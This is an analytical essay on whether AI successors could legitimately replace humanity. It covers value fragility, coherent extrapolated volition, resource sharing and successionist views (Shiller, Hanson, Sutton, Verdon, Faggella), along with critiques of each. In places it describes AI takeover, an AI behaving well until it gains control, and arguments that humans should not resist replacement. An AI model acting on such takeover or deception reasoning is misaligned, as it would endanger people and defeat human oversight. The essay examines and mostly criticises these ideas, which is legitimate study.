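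An intelligent being would not necessarily get bored. Novelty is useful to a maximiser only while it might still turn up something better. Once further searching is likely to lose more than it gains, the maximiser should repeat the best option found so far. Humans want some novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky thinks is an accident of how we evolved. A superintelligence would also not correct mistaken goals, because it would judge any correction by the goals it already had. His standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It would keep that goal because caring about anything else would lead to fewer paperclips.

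Some people say they are too broad-minded to impose human values on the future. Yudkowsky argues that they are usually picturing curious, conscious aliens with lives of their own. If a universe of paperclips would disappoint them, they have a standard, and it exists only in human brains. I think this is right, but it leaves open how much of the human standard a successor needs.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, treats value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. They don't in one simple case. Suppose an AI maximises U + W, where U stands for human values in full and W is some foreign goal that can never add more than one unit. The AI will never give up more than one unit of U to get W, so if one unit matters little by human standards, it will make a world nearly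 as good as the best possible one. *On the fragility of values* uses a sum of this kind to argue that human values are fairly robust once someone has spelled them out, and that the danger lies in spelling them out wrongly. Yudkowsky's examples all involve values spelled out wrongly, since each starts by leaving something out.

A commenter on that post objects that things can be plentiful without anyone aiming at them, as carbon dioxide is today. This is true of by-products, and a machine civilisation might produce some happiness that way. Relying on this would be unwise, because the civilisation might equally produce suffering.

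*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that people who expect nothing good from unaligned AI are often picturing the paperclip maximiser, or some other mind with more or less random preferences. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so their values may well be closer to ours than a random mind's would be. But the superintelligence that lacked boredom had nearly all our values, and Yudkowsky claims that even this may not be enough for a good future.

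### Coherent extrapolated volition

If successors need human values, that leaves open whose values to use and how to handle people's mistakes. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that an AI should work this out from the people now alive. He uses "volition" to mean roughly what a person would want if they weren't making a mistake. For example, if Fred wants a diamond and decides on box A, but the diamond is in box B, his volition is for box B.

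The AI would first model every living person's mind, then predict what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together" with everyone else. For example, the third condition matters if Fred has decided to kill Steve and believes he is doing it to protect others. If Fred's real motive is hatred, and he thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill, then the killing is not part of his volition.

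The AI would also estimate how far to trust each prediction. Yudkowsky names three problems: "spread", when a person's wishes could go several ways; "muddle", when they contradict each other; and "distance", when the wish would be hard to explain to the person as they are now. The AI would then look for where people's predicted wishes agree. A firm view held by 10 per cent can counter a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent, and it takes less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake hugely for reasons we can't grasp, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

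The procedure produces a design for whatever should replace it, which might be another superintelligence, a constitution, or something that isn't an AI. If people's volitions turned out to be too chaotic to predict, the AI would call a programmer or shut down.

The procedure therefore neither requires artificial successors nor rules them out, and it doesn't guarantee a place for biological humans. Yudkowsky lists things about a good future that might horrify people today, including the possibility that everyone will "be uploaded whether they like it or not". He raises this to ask whether the past should have a veto over the future, not to recommend it. But extrapolated humanity might choose compulsory uploading, and if the process were destructive, it would kill everyone according to biological theories of personal identity.

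The procedure protects people now alive by taking account of their wish to live. In the same essay, Yudkowsky writes that the trillions or octillions of people who may live later might seem to matter far more than the six billion then alive, but that the six billion carry the seed of what comes later. He also says he values their lives and liberties, and he lists defending humans separately from defending the future of humankind. But the procedure relies on a prediction of what people would want, which can contradict what they say. Yudkowsky thinks that between humans, if one person has heard another's argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, but he holds a superintelligence to different rules. In the more recent conversation that Torres quotes, he was inclined to let a living person refuse the brain upgrades, so his own wishes for the future seem to give an actual refusal more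 weight than his procedure does.

A selfish majority is another danger. If 80 per cent of people, even after extrapolation, didn't care about fairness, they might vote to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since this wouldn't harm the voters. Yudkowsky concedes that this is a real possibility. He refuses to prevent it with a list of rights, because he expects he would get at least three out of ten wrong and because writing one would mean imposing his own views on everybody. As a safeguard, he suggests a Last Judge, a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the answer was no, the programmers could try again, but Yudkowsky would allow them three attempts at most.

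Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, includes a note from 2023 in which Yudkowsky accepts a further objection. It concerns a way of combining people's wishes in which everyone bargains, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person gets to decide everything. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If an empty universe scores 0 and heaven scores 1, the lottery is worth

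0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

to everyone else. That is worse than an empty universe. The other 99 per cent would therefore let the 1 per cent use all the resources in existence, so long as they didn't use them to build hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out starting from the lottery, and said that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to carry out the procedure.

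Arbital presents the procedure as a target for a second superintelligence at the earliest. The first should do some limited task that gets humanity out of immediate danger. In the 2023 note, Yudkowsky doubts that unenhanced humans should attempt the procedure at all, even with a long time to deliberate. This fits his later hope that enhanced researchers will solve alignment. It also means the best-known account of what makes a successor acceptable gives us no test we could apply now.

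### Successors that nobody aligned

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes "a Disneyland without children", a civilisation far richer and more complex than ours in which nobody is conscious and there is no one whose welfare matters. This could happen without any single AI seizing power. In one version, competing firms break uploaded minds into separate functions, keep the profitable ones, and combine them in new ways. If collections of unconscious parts work more efficiently than whole conscious minds, the firms that keep whole minds go out of business. Such a world would have science, industry and perhaps something resembling art, so an outsider might easily mistake it for a great success.

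Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, asked in his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* whether an AI could be a good successor even if its makers had failed to align it. He counted an AI as a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, the unaligned AI would have to be worth more than 90 per cent as much as an aligned one.

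Christiano thought people are too ready to compare AIs to children, and that comparing them to companies would be just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo that spread through the galaxy maximising profit, or some distorted version of profit, might be worth nothing. He also warned against confusing whether an AI deserves moral concern with whether we should be happy for it to get what it wants. He thought an AI's wants matter far more in the long run than its experiences, because its wants determine what happens to everything else.

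Christiano nevertheless believed that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. In his argument, we simulate evolution until it produces a civilisation slightly less mature than our own, then show its members the real world and give them control of it. If every civilisation did this, each would give up one world and receive another, which seems better than everyone accepting a 10 per cent risk of extinction. Selfish civilisations could take a new world without giving up their old one, so the simulators would test the candidates and hand over only to those that would have done the same themselves. Christiano conceded that this is a hopelessly impractical way to build an AI, and meant it only to show that an unaligned AI could be a good successor.

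One of Christiano's readers replied that if we would gladly hand the universe to such a civilisation, it must be because its values are much like ours. I agree, and this brings Christiano's view closer to Yudkowsky's than it first appears. His simulated people inherit nothing from human morality, so they are a counterexample to the claim that a successor must inherit it, but they don't show that a mind with very different values could be an acceptable successor.

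Christiano guessed that choosing a good unaligned successor could recover 25 per cent of the expected value we would otherwise lose by building unaligned AI, though he could imagine changing the figure to zero or to more than 90. For example, if there is a 40 per cent chance that we fail to align AI and lose everything, the future is worth 60 per cent of its potential on average, and recovering a quarter of the loss would raise that to 70. He still treated this as a fallback, because an aligned AI leaves us free to decide later whether to hand over. He also said he was thinking mainly about the rest of the universe, not what would happen to us on Earth. An AI could therefore meet his definition of a good successor and still kill everybody, although people who took the same test with their own lives in mind might answer it differently.

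### Killing as a separate objection

Carlsmith's essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024) applies the fragility argument to people. If small differences in values lead to very different outcomes under extreme optimisation, then your neighbour's values might be nearly as alien to you as an AI's. Anyone who tried to seize control of the future for this reason would be acting much like the AI they feared.

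People with different values have found ways to live together, mostly by respecting each other's lives, property and freedom. Carlsmith suggests that we should want the same respect from AIs, and offer it to them where we safely can. This gives him an objection to murderous AIs that doesn't depend on their values. On this view, an AI wrongs people if it kills them and takes their property, however well it then uses the stars, but not merely by having strange values.

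The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reaches a similar conclusion in *Should the Future Be Human?* (2024). He begins with a reported quarrel in which Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a speciesist for siding with humanity. Alexander would want AIs that replaced us to be conscious, to exist as individuals, and to care about something like art, science and philosophy. He doubts that any of these comes automatically with intelligence, and he doesn't expect humans and AIs to merge by default.

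Alexander then supposes that the AIs have every quality on his list, and finds that he still objects. If an alien fleet were on its way to kill us and take the Earth, we would fight back, and few people would first ask whether the aliens were conscious or had good taste in music. Some readers argued that this intuition is unreliable, because we admire resistance partly for deterring the next invader, and AI would replace humanity only once. But a woman attacked in her home is justified in defending herself even if doing so deters no future burglars. Other readers raised a better objection, asking why art should matter if the successors were happy without it. This counts against Alexander's list of qualities but not against his point about killing.

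### Dividing the future

The future may be large enough for humans and their artificial successors to share. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom consider "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. They compare three policies: all resources to humans, all to the super-beneficiaries, or 99.99 per cent to the super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of well-being, should think the third policy about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. They suggest that the third may also be over 90 per cent as good as the first by ordinary human standards, because total resources would be so enormous.

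*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) puts the number of stars that could eventually be reached at 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰. Using the lower figure, if humans kept 0.01 per cent, they would have 10¹⁴ stars, or 12,500 for each of eight billion people. If they took everything, each person would have 125 million. There seems to be little that a person could do with 125 million stars but not with 12,500.

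In the early years, the same share would be a disaster. In an economy the size of 2017's, which was $81 trillion, 0.01 per cent would pay each person about one dollar a year. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that giving each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 an income of $40,000 a year would take $304 trillion annually. If humans received 5 per cent of output, the world economy would have to be about 75 times its 2017 size. If they received 0.01 per cent, it would have to be about 37,500 times that size, which takes roughly fifteen doublings. That would take more than 500 years at the past century's rate of about 35 years per doubling of output per person, or fifteen months at the monthly doublings that Hanson thinks possible after human-level AI. An agreement to share the future would therefore have to guarantee people a decent amount from the start, as well as a percentage.

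Bostrom and colleagues also argue that everyone alive at the transition to superintelligence should get some share of the benefit, because everyone will have borne some of the risk. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Superintelligence may kill her if it goes wrong, so fairness requires that she gain something if it goes right. An AI that killed everyone would fail this requirement even if it went on to found a wonderful civilisation.

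The requirement does not give the girl a say in whether to take the risk. She receives her share if the gamble succeeds but may die if it fails, and nobody can compensate her if she dies. A promised share of the benefits won't satisfy people who think it wrong to expose others to a serious risk of death without asking them.

Today, it matters a good deal whether a rich country gives away 0.1 or 1 per cent of its income. In a vastly richer world, 0.1 per cent might be enough to give everyone an excellent life, so whoever controlled the resources might need to be only slightly generous. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for very small quantities. It makes the problem of fragile values look smaller in one way, since a successor would need only a trace of concern for us. But no amount of wealth will help us if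 the successor's makers leave out that concern.

An essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes dividing space by distance. Current values would govern the region around us, and AIs would use the distant parts of the universe to produce as much value as possible. The essay argues that these AIs need only improve on the future we would otherwise get, which may be poor, and that human values will change greatly over long periods anyway. The arrangement would spare the people now alive, as long as the AIs kept to it once they were far stronger than humans.

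| Who | Consciousness | Recognisable values | Consent | People now alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2004 and 2009) | Required | Required in detail | Of our better-informed selves | Their wish to live counts, but a prediction of their wishes can override what they say |
| Bostrom (2014, and with co-authors in 2020 and 2021) | Required, or some other kind of welfare | Many kinds of mind acceptable | Important, but easy for a superintelligence to undermine | All should share in the benefits |
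| Christiano (2018) | Less important than what the AI wants | Good enough to beat his gamble | No separate condition | Set aside |
| Carlsmith (2024) | A reason to treat AIs well | Respect for others matters more than agreement | Central | Killing them is wrong whatever follows |
| Alexander (2024) | Required | Individuality, and something like art, science and philosophy | No separate condition | Killing them is wrong whatever follows |

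### Checking a successor before the handover

None of these conditions would be easy to confirm in advance. There is no accepted test for machine consciousness. A language model trained on human writing can describe an inner life whether or not it has one, and Christiano expected developers to be able to build systems optimised to seem sympathetic. He feared a world in which an AI resembling PepsiCo was better than humans at seeming human, and anyone who doubted it looked like a monster. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the opposite mistake is also possible, because a digital mind could suffer inside a processor with no face or voice to show it.

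Values are no easier to check, because an AI that wanted control would have every reason to behave well until it got it. Christiano's simulated civilisations avoid this problem only because they believe their world is real, and we would have to keep deceiving minds that might be cleverer than ours. Yudkowsky's Last Judge can only answer yes or no, so a no would not show whether the future is bad or the judge's values are out of date. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 would probably be appalled by much of it, including some of what we count as moral progress.

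We might instead ask people whether they accept the successor. Bostrom and colleagues warn that a superintelligence could perhaps talk almost anyone into almost anything, so their agreement would prove very little. They suggest that consent might count only if the person had a capable AI adviser or guardian. That would help, but we would first need an AI we could trust as the adviser, which is much the same problem as before.

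The survival of people now alive is the only condition anyone could check by observation, but the evidence would not be available until after the handover.

### Who decides

The people who build the first superintelligence will decide whose wishes it follows unless someone stops them. Yudkowsky insists that they deserve no larger vote than anyone else, but he admits that they must still choose the definition of volition on which everything else depends. Arbital suggests that people could agree on a procedure now, while nobody knows what it will recommend. If Alice wants the AI to follow only her wishes, she can give Carol and Dennis no good reason to prefer hers to Bob's, so they may all agree to include everyone. This argument depends on ignorance, and it would weaken quickly if one government or company thought it was about to build superintelligence first.

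In this argument, "everyone" means every living human. If some AIs were already conscious when the decision was made, excluding them would be hard to justify, but letting them vote would be dangerous. A digital mind that doubled its copies every hour would outnumber eight billion people in 33 hours. Bostrom and colleagues see three options for a democracy in that position: deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new ones, or let political power go to whoever can pay for the most copies. One version of the first option would divide a voter's vote among its copies, so that copying brought no advantage. That would protect the humans, but each copy would have only a fraction of a vote, even if it was as much a person as any human.

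### Control now and freedom later

A cautious developer would keep an AI confined, test it, and retrain it whenever its goals looked wrong. If the AI is conscious and has its own interests, treating it this way may be a serious wrong. Carlsmith takes seriously both the possibility that AIs deserve gentleness and the possibility that they will try to kill us.

Bostrom and colleagues note in a footnote that it may be feasible to design an AI with human-level intelligence that has no interest in being free, so that making it serve would not harm it. This might work well for a servant, but it is a strange way to prepare a successor. Yudkowsky's short description of a future worth having includes beings who are "freely choosing". An AI designed never to want its freedom may be unable to do that, and it would not complain. The safest AI for humans to control may therefore have to be a different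 machine from the best one to inherit the future.

The best defence of control is Christiano's point that it keeps options open. If people keep control of AI and later conclude that some AIs deserve freedom, they can grant it then, but they can't take back a universe they have given away. This assumes that somebody will eventually be willing to give up control. People who live off the work of controlled AIs will have a strong motive to find the evidence that AIs deserve freedom inconclusive. Yudkowsky's procedure gradually moves humans to direct voting as they become wise enough for it, but it sets no comparable point at which AIs get a vote. Waiting could also do great harm to the controlled AIs, since most of the minds that ever exist may be digital.

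## The case for letting AI replace humanity, and who supports it

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Christiano would hand the future to machines only on conditions that nobody yet knows how to check. Successionists set much weaker conditions, and some think it is wrong even to try to stop AI from replacing us. Most of the best-known successionists come from AI research or technology companies, and few work on AI safety. But they start from a premise many AI-risk theorists share, that a mind's moral worth doesn't depend on whether it runs on neurons or chips.

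### From equal worth to replacement

The argument has five steps:

1. A being matters morally because of its mind, for example because it is conscious or can have a good life. The material of its body is irrelevant.
2. AI systems could have the qualities that matter, and more of them than humans have.
3. Preferring humans just because they are human is therefore a prejudice, like racism.
4. Humans and AIs will need the same land, energy and materials, and AIs will get more value out of them.
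5. So we should let AIs replace us.

In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett defends something close to the first three. He thinks future AIs are quite likely to be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count morally. He argues that we would need a specific ethical reason to treat them as property, since we would never treat a human child or adult that way, and that being made of silicon is not such a reason.

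These three steps give AIs a claim to equal consideration, but they don't give anyone a reason to want humans gone. A stranger may matter as much as a homeowner, and may even get more pleasure from the house, but the homeowner doesn't have to move out. Getting from equal worth to replacement requires a further rule that resources should go to whoever can turn them into the most well-being. Total utilitarians accept that rule, but most other people don't. Even utilitarians have little reason to insist on replacement if the future is very large, because leaving humans 0.01 per cent of it, as in Shulman and Bostrom's example, would barely reduce total well-being.

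### Shiller's careful version

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) supplies the missing steps in the argument. Shiller assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way we choose, so that they could fall in love, write novels and enjoy mathematics. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out ageing, cruelty and other traits that make human lives worse. He thinks that once such creatures can live significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote the resources to them.

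The argument rests on what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. It holds that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations where we can do so at a comparatively small sacrifice to ourselves, even if our choice changes who those generations are. He defends it from a principle that people find easier to accept, that we shouldn't enrich ourselves when the harm to the future would far outweigh our gain. Like Greaves and MacAskill in their reply to the non-identity problem, he appeals to climate change.

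Shiller thinks the distinction between a duty not to harm the future and a duty to improve it doesn't hold when our choices determine who will exist. In that case, we can't make any particular future person better or worse off. We can only choose between populations, so a duty not to choose the worse-off population looks much like a duty to choose the better-off one. He adds that nearly every large policy does some harm in the distant future, so if only harms counted, we could hardly do anything.

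Parents who can select among possible children already face a small version of this choice, and the philosopher Julian Savulescu has argued that they should choose the child they expect to have the best life. Shiller extends the idea to artificial children.

Shiller's plan involves no force or suicide. He imagines humanity dwindling over generations, with the last humans enjoying the company of their artificial progeny. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and eight billion people would shrink to one in 33 generations, or about a thousand years.

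But almost everyone would have to take part, and Shiller doesn't want to bar anyone from having natural children. He claims only that replacement would be the good and decent choice, which may fall short of a duty. If 1 per cent of people declined and their numbers grew by 1 per cent a year, those 80 million people would become eight billion in less than 500 years. A voluntary plan could therefore greatly shrink humanity for a time, but could hardly make it extinct.

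Shiller allows that we might keep small communities of humans for the sake of diversity. If he accepts that, his aim is to give most resources to the beings who would benefit most from them, rather than to make humans extinct. That is a far milder proposal, and many people could live well under it.

Shiller also considers improving humans instead. He argues that starting from scratch will probably be easier, because evolution didn't make our bodies easy to repair, and that even perfected humans would need a great deal of food and space. Uploading would weaken this reply. If engineers can reproduce whatever neurons do, as Shiller assumes, they could perhaps run existing people on computers, where they wouldn't need food.

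An even more important assumption is that we can choose the traits of artificial minds, which amounts to assuming that somebody has solved alignment. Shiller finds "something selfish" in the fear that we won't be able to predict or control minds smarter than ours. But if that fear is correct, we can't build the kind, wise and healthy creatures his argument depends on. Anyone persuaded by him should want safety research to succeed before the replacement begins.

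Shiller says readers may take the paper as a reductio, an argument whose conclusion is so unwelcome that we should reject one of its assumptions. He thinks sceptics could deny that we can make artificial minds or know that we have made them, that anything could replace human value, or that we owe much to future generations. They could also dispute his view that the end of humanity would be a comparatively small loss to people now alive as long as they are comfortable, since many of them care a great deal about having human grandchildren.

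The philosopher John Danaher makes a gentler case in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. He argues that artificial offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. His argument supports adding artificial beings to the world, and it applies equally if humans continue to exist.

### Evolution and descent

Unlike Shiller, most of the people who made successionism well known appeal to evolution, and they are less careful about who gets hurt.

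Larry Page has never set out his view at length, and what we know of it comes from other people. The quarrel in which he called Musk a speciesist took place at Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, according to the Business Insider report that Alexander quotes in *Should The Future Be Human?* The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in his book *Life 3.0* that Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and thought it wrong to restrain it. David Price retold this in a Wall Street Journal essay of October 2025, and the extracts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* date the conversation to 2017, the year Tegmark's book came out. Lovely (2024), in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, adds that Page has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "sentimental nonsense". These reports suggest that Page wouldn't hold AI back to protect humans, though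 he doesn't say in any of them that humans ought to die.

Robin Hanson developed the evolutionary argument in his Quillette article *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), whose title borrows Moravec's phrase. Hanson argues that AIs will "literally" be our descendants, and thinks that people who fear them wrongly picture an alien invasion. He defines genes as whatever parts of us code for our behaviour and our descendants' behaviour. He says that most human genes in this sense have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. In his view, we are now giving AIs our tendencies towards laughter, friendship, art, markets and law, and they will pass these on to the AIs they build. He argues that because natural selection favours creatures that help their descendants, an instinct to fight our AI descendants would be an evolutionary mistake.

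Hanson draws an analogy with a proposal to forbid anyone to leave Earth, on the grounds that space is so much bigger that its inhabitants would one day dominate and might even kill everyone here. He thinks such a ban would be foolish because no space people exist yet, so we have no side to take.

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about cultural evolution, says Hanson overlooks a basic distinction. The natural distinction to draw here is between genes and memes, the units of culture that people pass on by imitation. A novelist may shape the minds of millions of readers, but she doesn't leave them her house. Hanson could answer that she might still care more about her books than about a disappointing nephew, as some people do. But that depends on her values, and natural selection can't settle what she should value, since it also favors a man who secretly fathers a hundred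 children.

Hanson allows one exception in the space analogy, which is that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be badly suited to space. In the case of AI, this exception covers almost everybody, because most people's descendants will be biological and so badly suited to competing with machines. Hanson describes the choice as one between our generation and later ones, but the later generations include our grandchildren, and an AI that took everything would take it from them too.

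He doubts that AI will kill anyone soon. In August 2023 he thought AIs were at least decades from replacing humans in most job tasks and much further from being able to overwhelm us, and he saw no sign that they would want to. His argument about descendants doesn't depend on that forecast. He wants AIs free to change, and regards permanent alignment as enslavement or mind control.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, received the Turing Award in March 2025. Lovely reports that Sutton asked in a 2015 talk whether it would be so bad if AI killed us all, given that humans might not be the final form of intelligent life. In July 2023 he said that "we should not resist succession". When Price asked him whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton replied that there is nothing sacred about human DNA, and that it would be OK if we were really holding the universe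 back from being the best it could be.

Sutton also compares AIs to children, and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Few would, but parents do restrain a child who is about to hurt someone, and the law restrains adults, so the comparison does not justify letting AIs do as they like. Children also inherit human feelings, whereas developers would have to work out how to give them to AIs.

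Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as Beff Jezos, started effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. He borrows the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter tends to rearrange itself in ways that capture energy from its surroundings and disperse it. Verdon infers that the universe strongly favours futures with systems that capture energy ever more effectively, and he wants people to speed this up by developing advanced AI as fast as possible. He has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so he accepts that the process may continue in machines.

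Even if the physics is right, a tendency of matter can't make an outcome good. A forest fire disperses energy faster than the forest did, but that doesn't make the fire better. It is also hard to see why anyone would need to help bring about an outcome that physics already makes so likely.

### Worthy and unworthy successors

Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur and market researcher, gave successionism its most popular slogan, "worthy successor". He uses it to mean an AI so far beyond us that we would be glad to see it take over, and he wants AI developers to aim for one. He describes consciousness as a flame that humanity carries now. If AI could carry it much further, and have experiences better than any we can imagine, he thinks we should consider letting it do so.

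Unlike Verdon, Faggella has a reason to fear a badly made AI, because it might be an unworthy successor. He told Wired in June 2025 that, if anything, his group favored slowing AI down to make sure it was going in the right direction. This puts him fairly close to Christiano, except that Faggella's goal of a worthy AI successor is a fallback for Christiano.

The table counts someone as an AI-risk thinker if they expect that AI might destroy something of great value and argue for preventing it.

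| Who | What they favour | Whether humans survive | AI-risk thinker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page (2015, as others report it) | Digital minds left free to compete | No known requirement that we do | No |
| Shiller (2017) | Designed beings with better lives than ours | Voluntary decline over generations, perhaps with small communities left | No |
| Sutton (2015 to 2025) | Not resisting succession | An acceptable loss if we were holding the universe back | No, although he takes extinction seriously as a possibility |
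| Hanson (2023) | Artificial descendants who choose what to become | Expects no killing soon, and wouldn't restrict AI to make sure | No, a critic of the field |
| Verdon (from 2022) | The fastest possible growth of intelligence | No special concern for biological life | No, an opponent of slowing AI |
| Faggella (2025) | A successor worthy of taking over | Not required | Partly, since he fears an unworthy one |

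Most of the best-known successionists oppose AI safety, so their statements are poor evidence of what AI safety advocates want. Lovely notes that e/acc formed in reaction to calls to slow AI down, many of them from effective altruists.

### Objections and replies

One response is to accept the charge of speciesism. The AI researcher Nina Panickssery has defended preferring one's own kind. People don't usually think they need an impartial justification for putting their family first, and humans might say the same about their species. One objection is that racists also prefer their own kind, but racism is objectionable mainly because of what racists do to other people, and a group that refuses to die out does nothing to anyone. This partiality seems enough to justify keeping our lives and a fair share of resources, though it wouldn't justify tormenting conscious AIs or claiming the entire universe.

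If partiality allows people to pursue their own projects without justifying them to others, an AI developer might use it to defend building a successor, and the successor might use it to defend taking over. Anyone who defends partiality therefore also needs a rule against harming others. Under that rule, partiality no longer excuses the developer once the project puts other people's lives at risk.

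In *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Vox objects to ranking species from a cosmic vantage point. The article argues that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to us. This is a good answer to Verdon, and to Sutton's worry that we may be holding the universe back, because the universe has no interests. It works less well against Shiller, because his artificial creatures would be someone, and their lives would be valuable to them.

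Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, objects to the risk and doesn't argue about the worth of machine minds. When told about Page's and Sutton's views, he said to Lovely that they were "playing dice with humanity's future", and that it should be a crime to build AI that could overpower us and is designed to have interests of its own. Successionists could accept that nobody should take this gamble without permission, and then try to persuade people, but most of them don't seem to be waiting for permission.

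In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Pope Leo writes of a duty "to remain profoundly human" when AI threatens human dignity. Vox treats this as an example of a common response that welcomes technology for curing disease but rejects it for augmenting the species. It finds this response insufficient because *Homo sapiens* has always changed, and farming altered even our jaws. That is a fair criticism of anyone who wants humans to stay exactly as they are, but we can let people change themselves and still refuse to let something else replace them.

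The philosopher Shannon Vallor sees this outlook as a symptom of social problems. In an interview reproduced in *What's driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), she says that loneliness, exhaustion and failing institutions have left people with little faith in each other, and that some now present anti-humanism as a more enlightened frame of mind. She may well be right about the mood, but her explanation doesn't answer the argument for replacing humanity, which someone could accept without being lonely.

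### How common the view is

Vox's reporter attended an invitation-only Worthy Successor symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape US government AI policy. The organisers allowed her to name only the keynote speakers. Afterwards she joined Faggella and a couple of dozen guests for drinks and found that their views differed. Some were transhumanists who wanted to keep a version of humanity going. A biologist hoped to merge humans with AI and expected only a select group to make it through. A researcher at a major AI company said he was fine with humans not surviving, because AIs have learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on.

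Vox concludes that this is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. The evidence shows that at least one researcher at a leading company holds an extreme form of it, and that influential people are willing to hear it discussed. It can't show how many agree, because Faggella invited people who were likely to be interested, and they could attend without agreeing. One speaker, former member of Congress Brad Carson, wants AI to remain a tool. Faggella told him that he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree with him, which suggests that support for AI replacing humanity is rare elsewhere.

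Price called the view that AI should replace humanity a niche position with influential believers. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore recounts an interview with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who has often heard AI researchers say over dinner that people are too attached to their own species. Lanier thinks few people hold this belief, but that those who do are in positions of great influence. His impression deserves some weight because he has heard many such conversations. But shocking remarks are easier to remember than dull ones, and people sometimes say things at dinner that they wouldn't act on.

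Vox also mentions wealthy sympathisers. Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Sam Altman posted to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me". Neither is good evidence of successionism. Altman's post reads like a joke, and Andreessen insists in his manifesto that humans will always be the masters of technology. He also complains that delaying AI causes deaths, which suggests he cares about human lives.

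An estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of AI developers accept human replacement seems to go back to Andrew Critch, the AI researcher who coined the word "successionism". Critch recalled that more than 5 per cent of the AI professionals he had talked to about human extinction argued that it would be morally okay, and that about another 5 per cent thought it would be good. These figures rest on his memory of conversations with people who weren't a random sample, and people who enjoy arguing about extinction probably sought him out. The two groups also add up to at least 10 per cent, so "5 to 10" understates what he reported.

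AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) claims that a large fraction of people involved in AI development lean towards utilitarianism, and that they might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. The second claim needs separate evidence even if the first is right, because a utilitarian who doubts that AIs will be conscious or happy has good reason to want humans to survive.

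In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, including 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic ones, and compared opposing conclusions in 9,182 pairs. The disagreements came mainly from differing forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. In one pair they examined closely, Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, both treated human extinction as unacceptable. If successionism drove much of the public debate, we would expect more disagreements about values. But podcast guests may keep unpopular opinions to themselves, and the study found that value judgements were the premises speakers most often left unstated.

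Surveys of AI researchers mostly haven't asked whether it would be acceptable for AIs to replace humanity. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes thousands of written responses in which researchers worried mainly about more immediate social harms. This doesn't show whether they would mind being replaced, since a researcher may rank extinction low because it seems unlikely. A useful survey would ask a random sample of developers whether replacement would be acceptable, with separate versions in which people die, people choose to have no children, and the AIs feel nothing, but nobody seems to have published one.

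### What the public thinks

Opinion polls give a clearer picture of what everyone else thinks, although pollsters rarely ask about replacement directly. In an April 2023 YouGov poll of 20,810 American adults, 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. Lovely reports that strong majorities in the United States and Britain said no when pollsters asked whether they wanted AI at or beyond human level.

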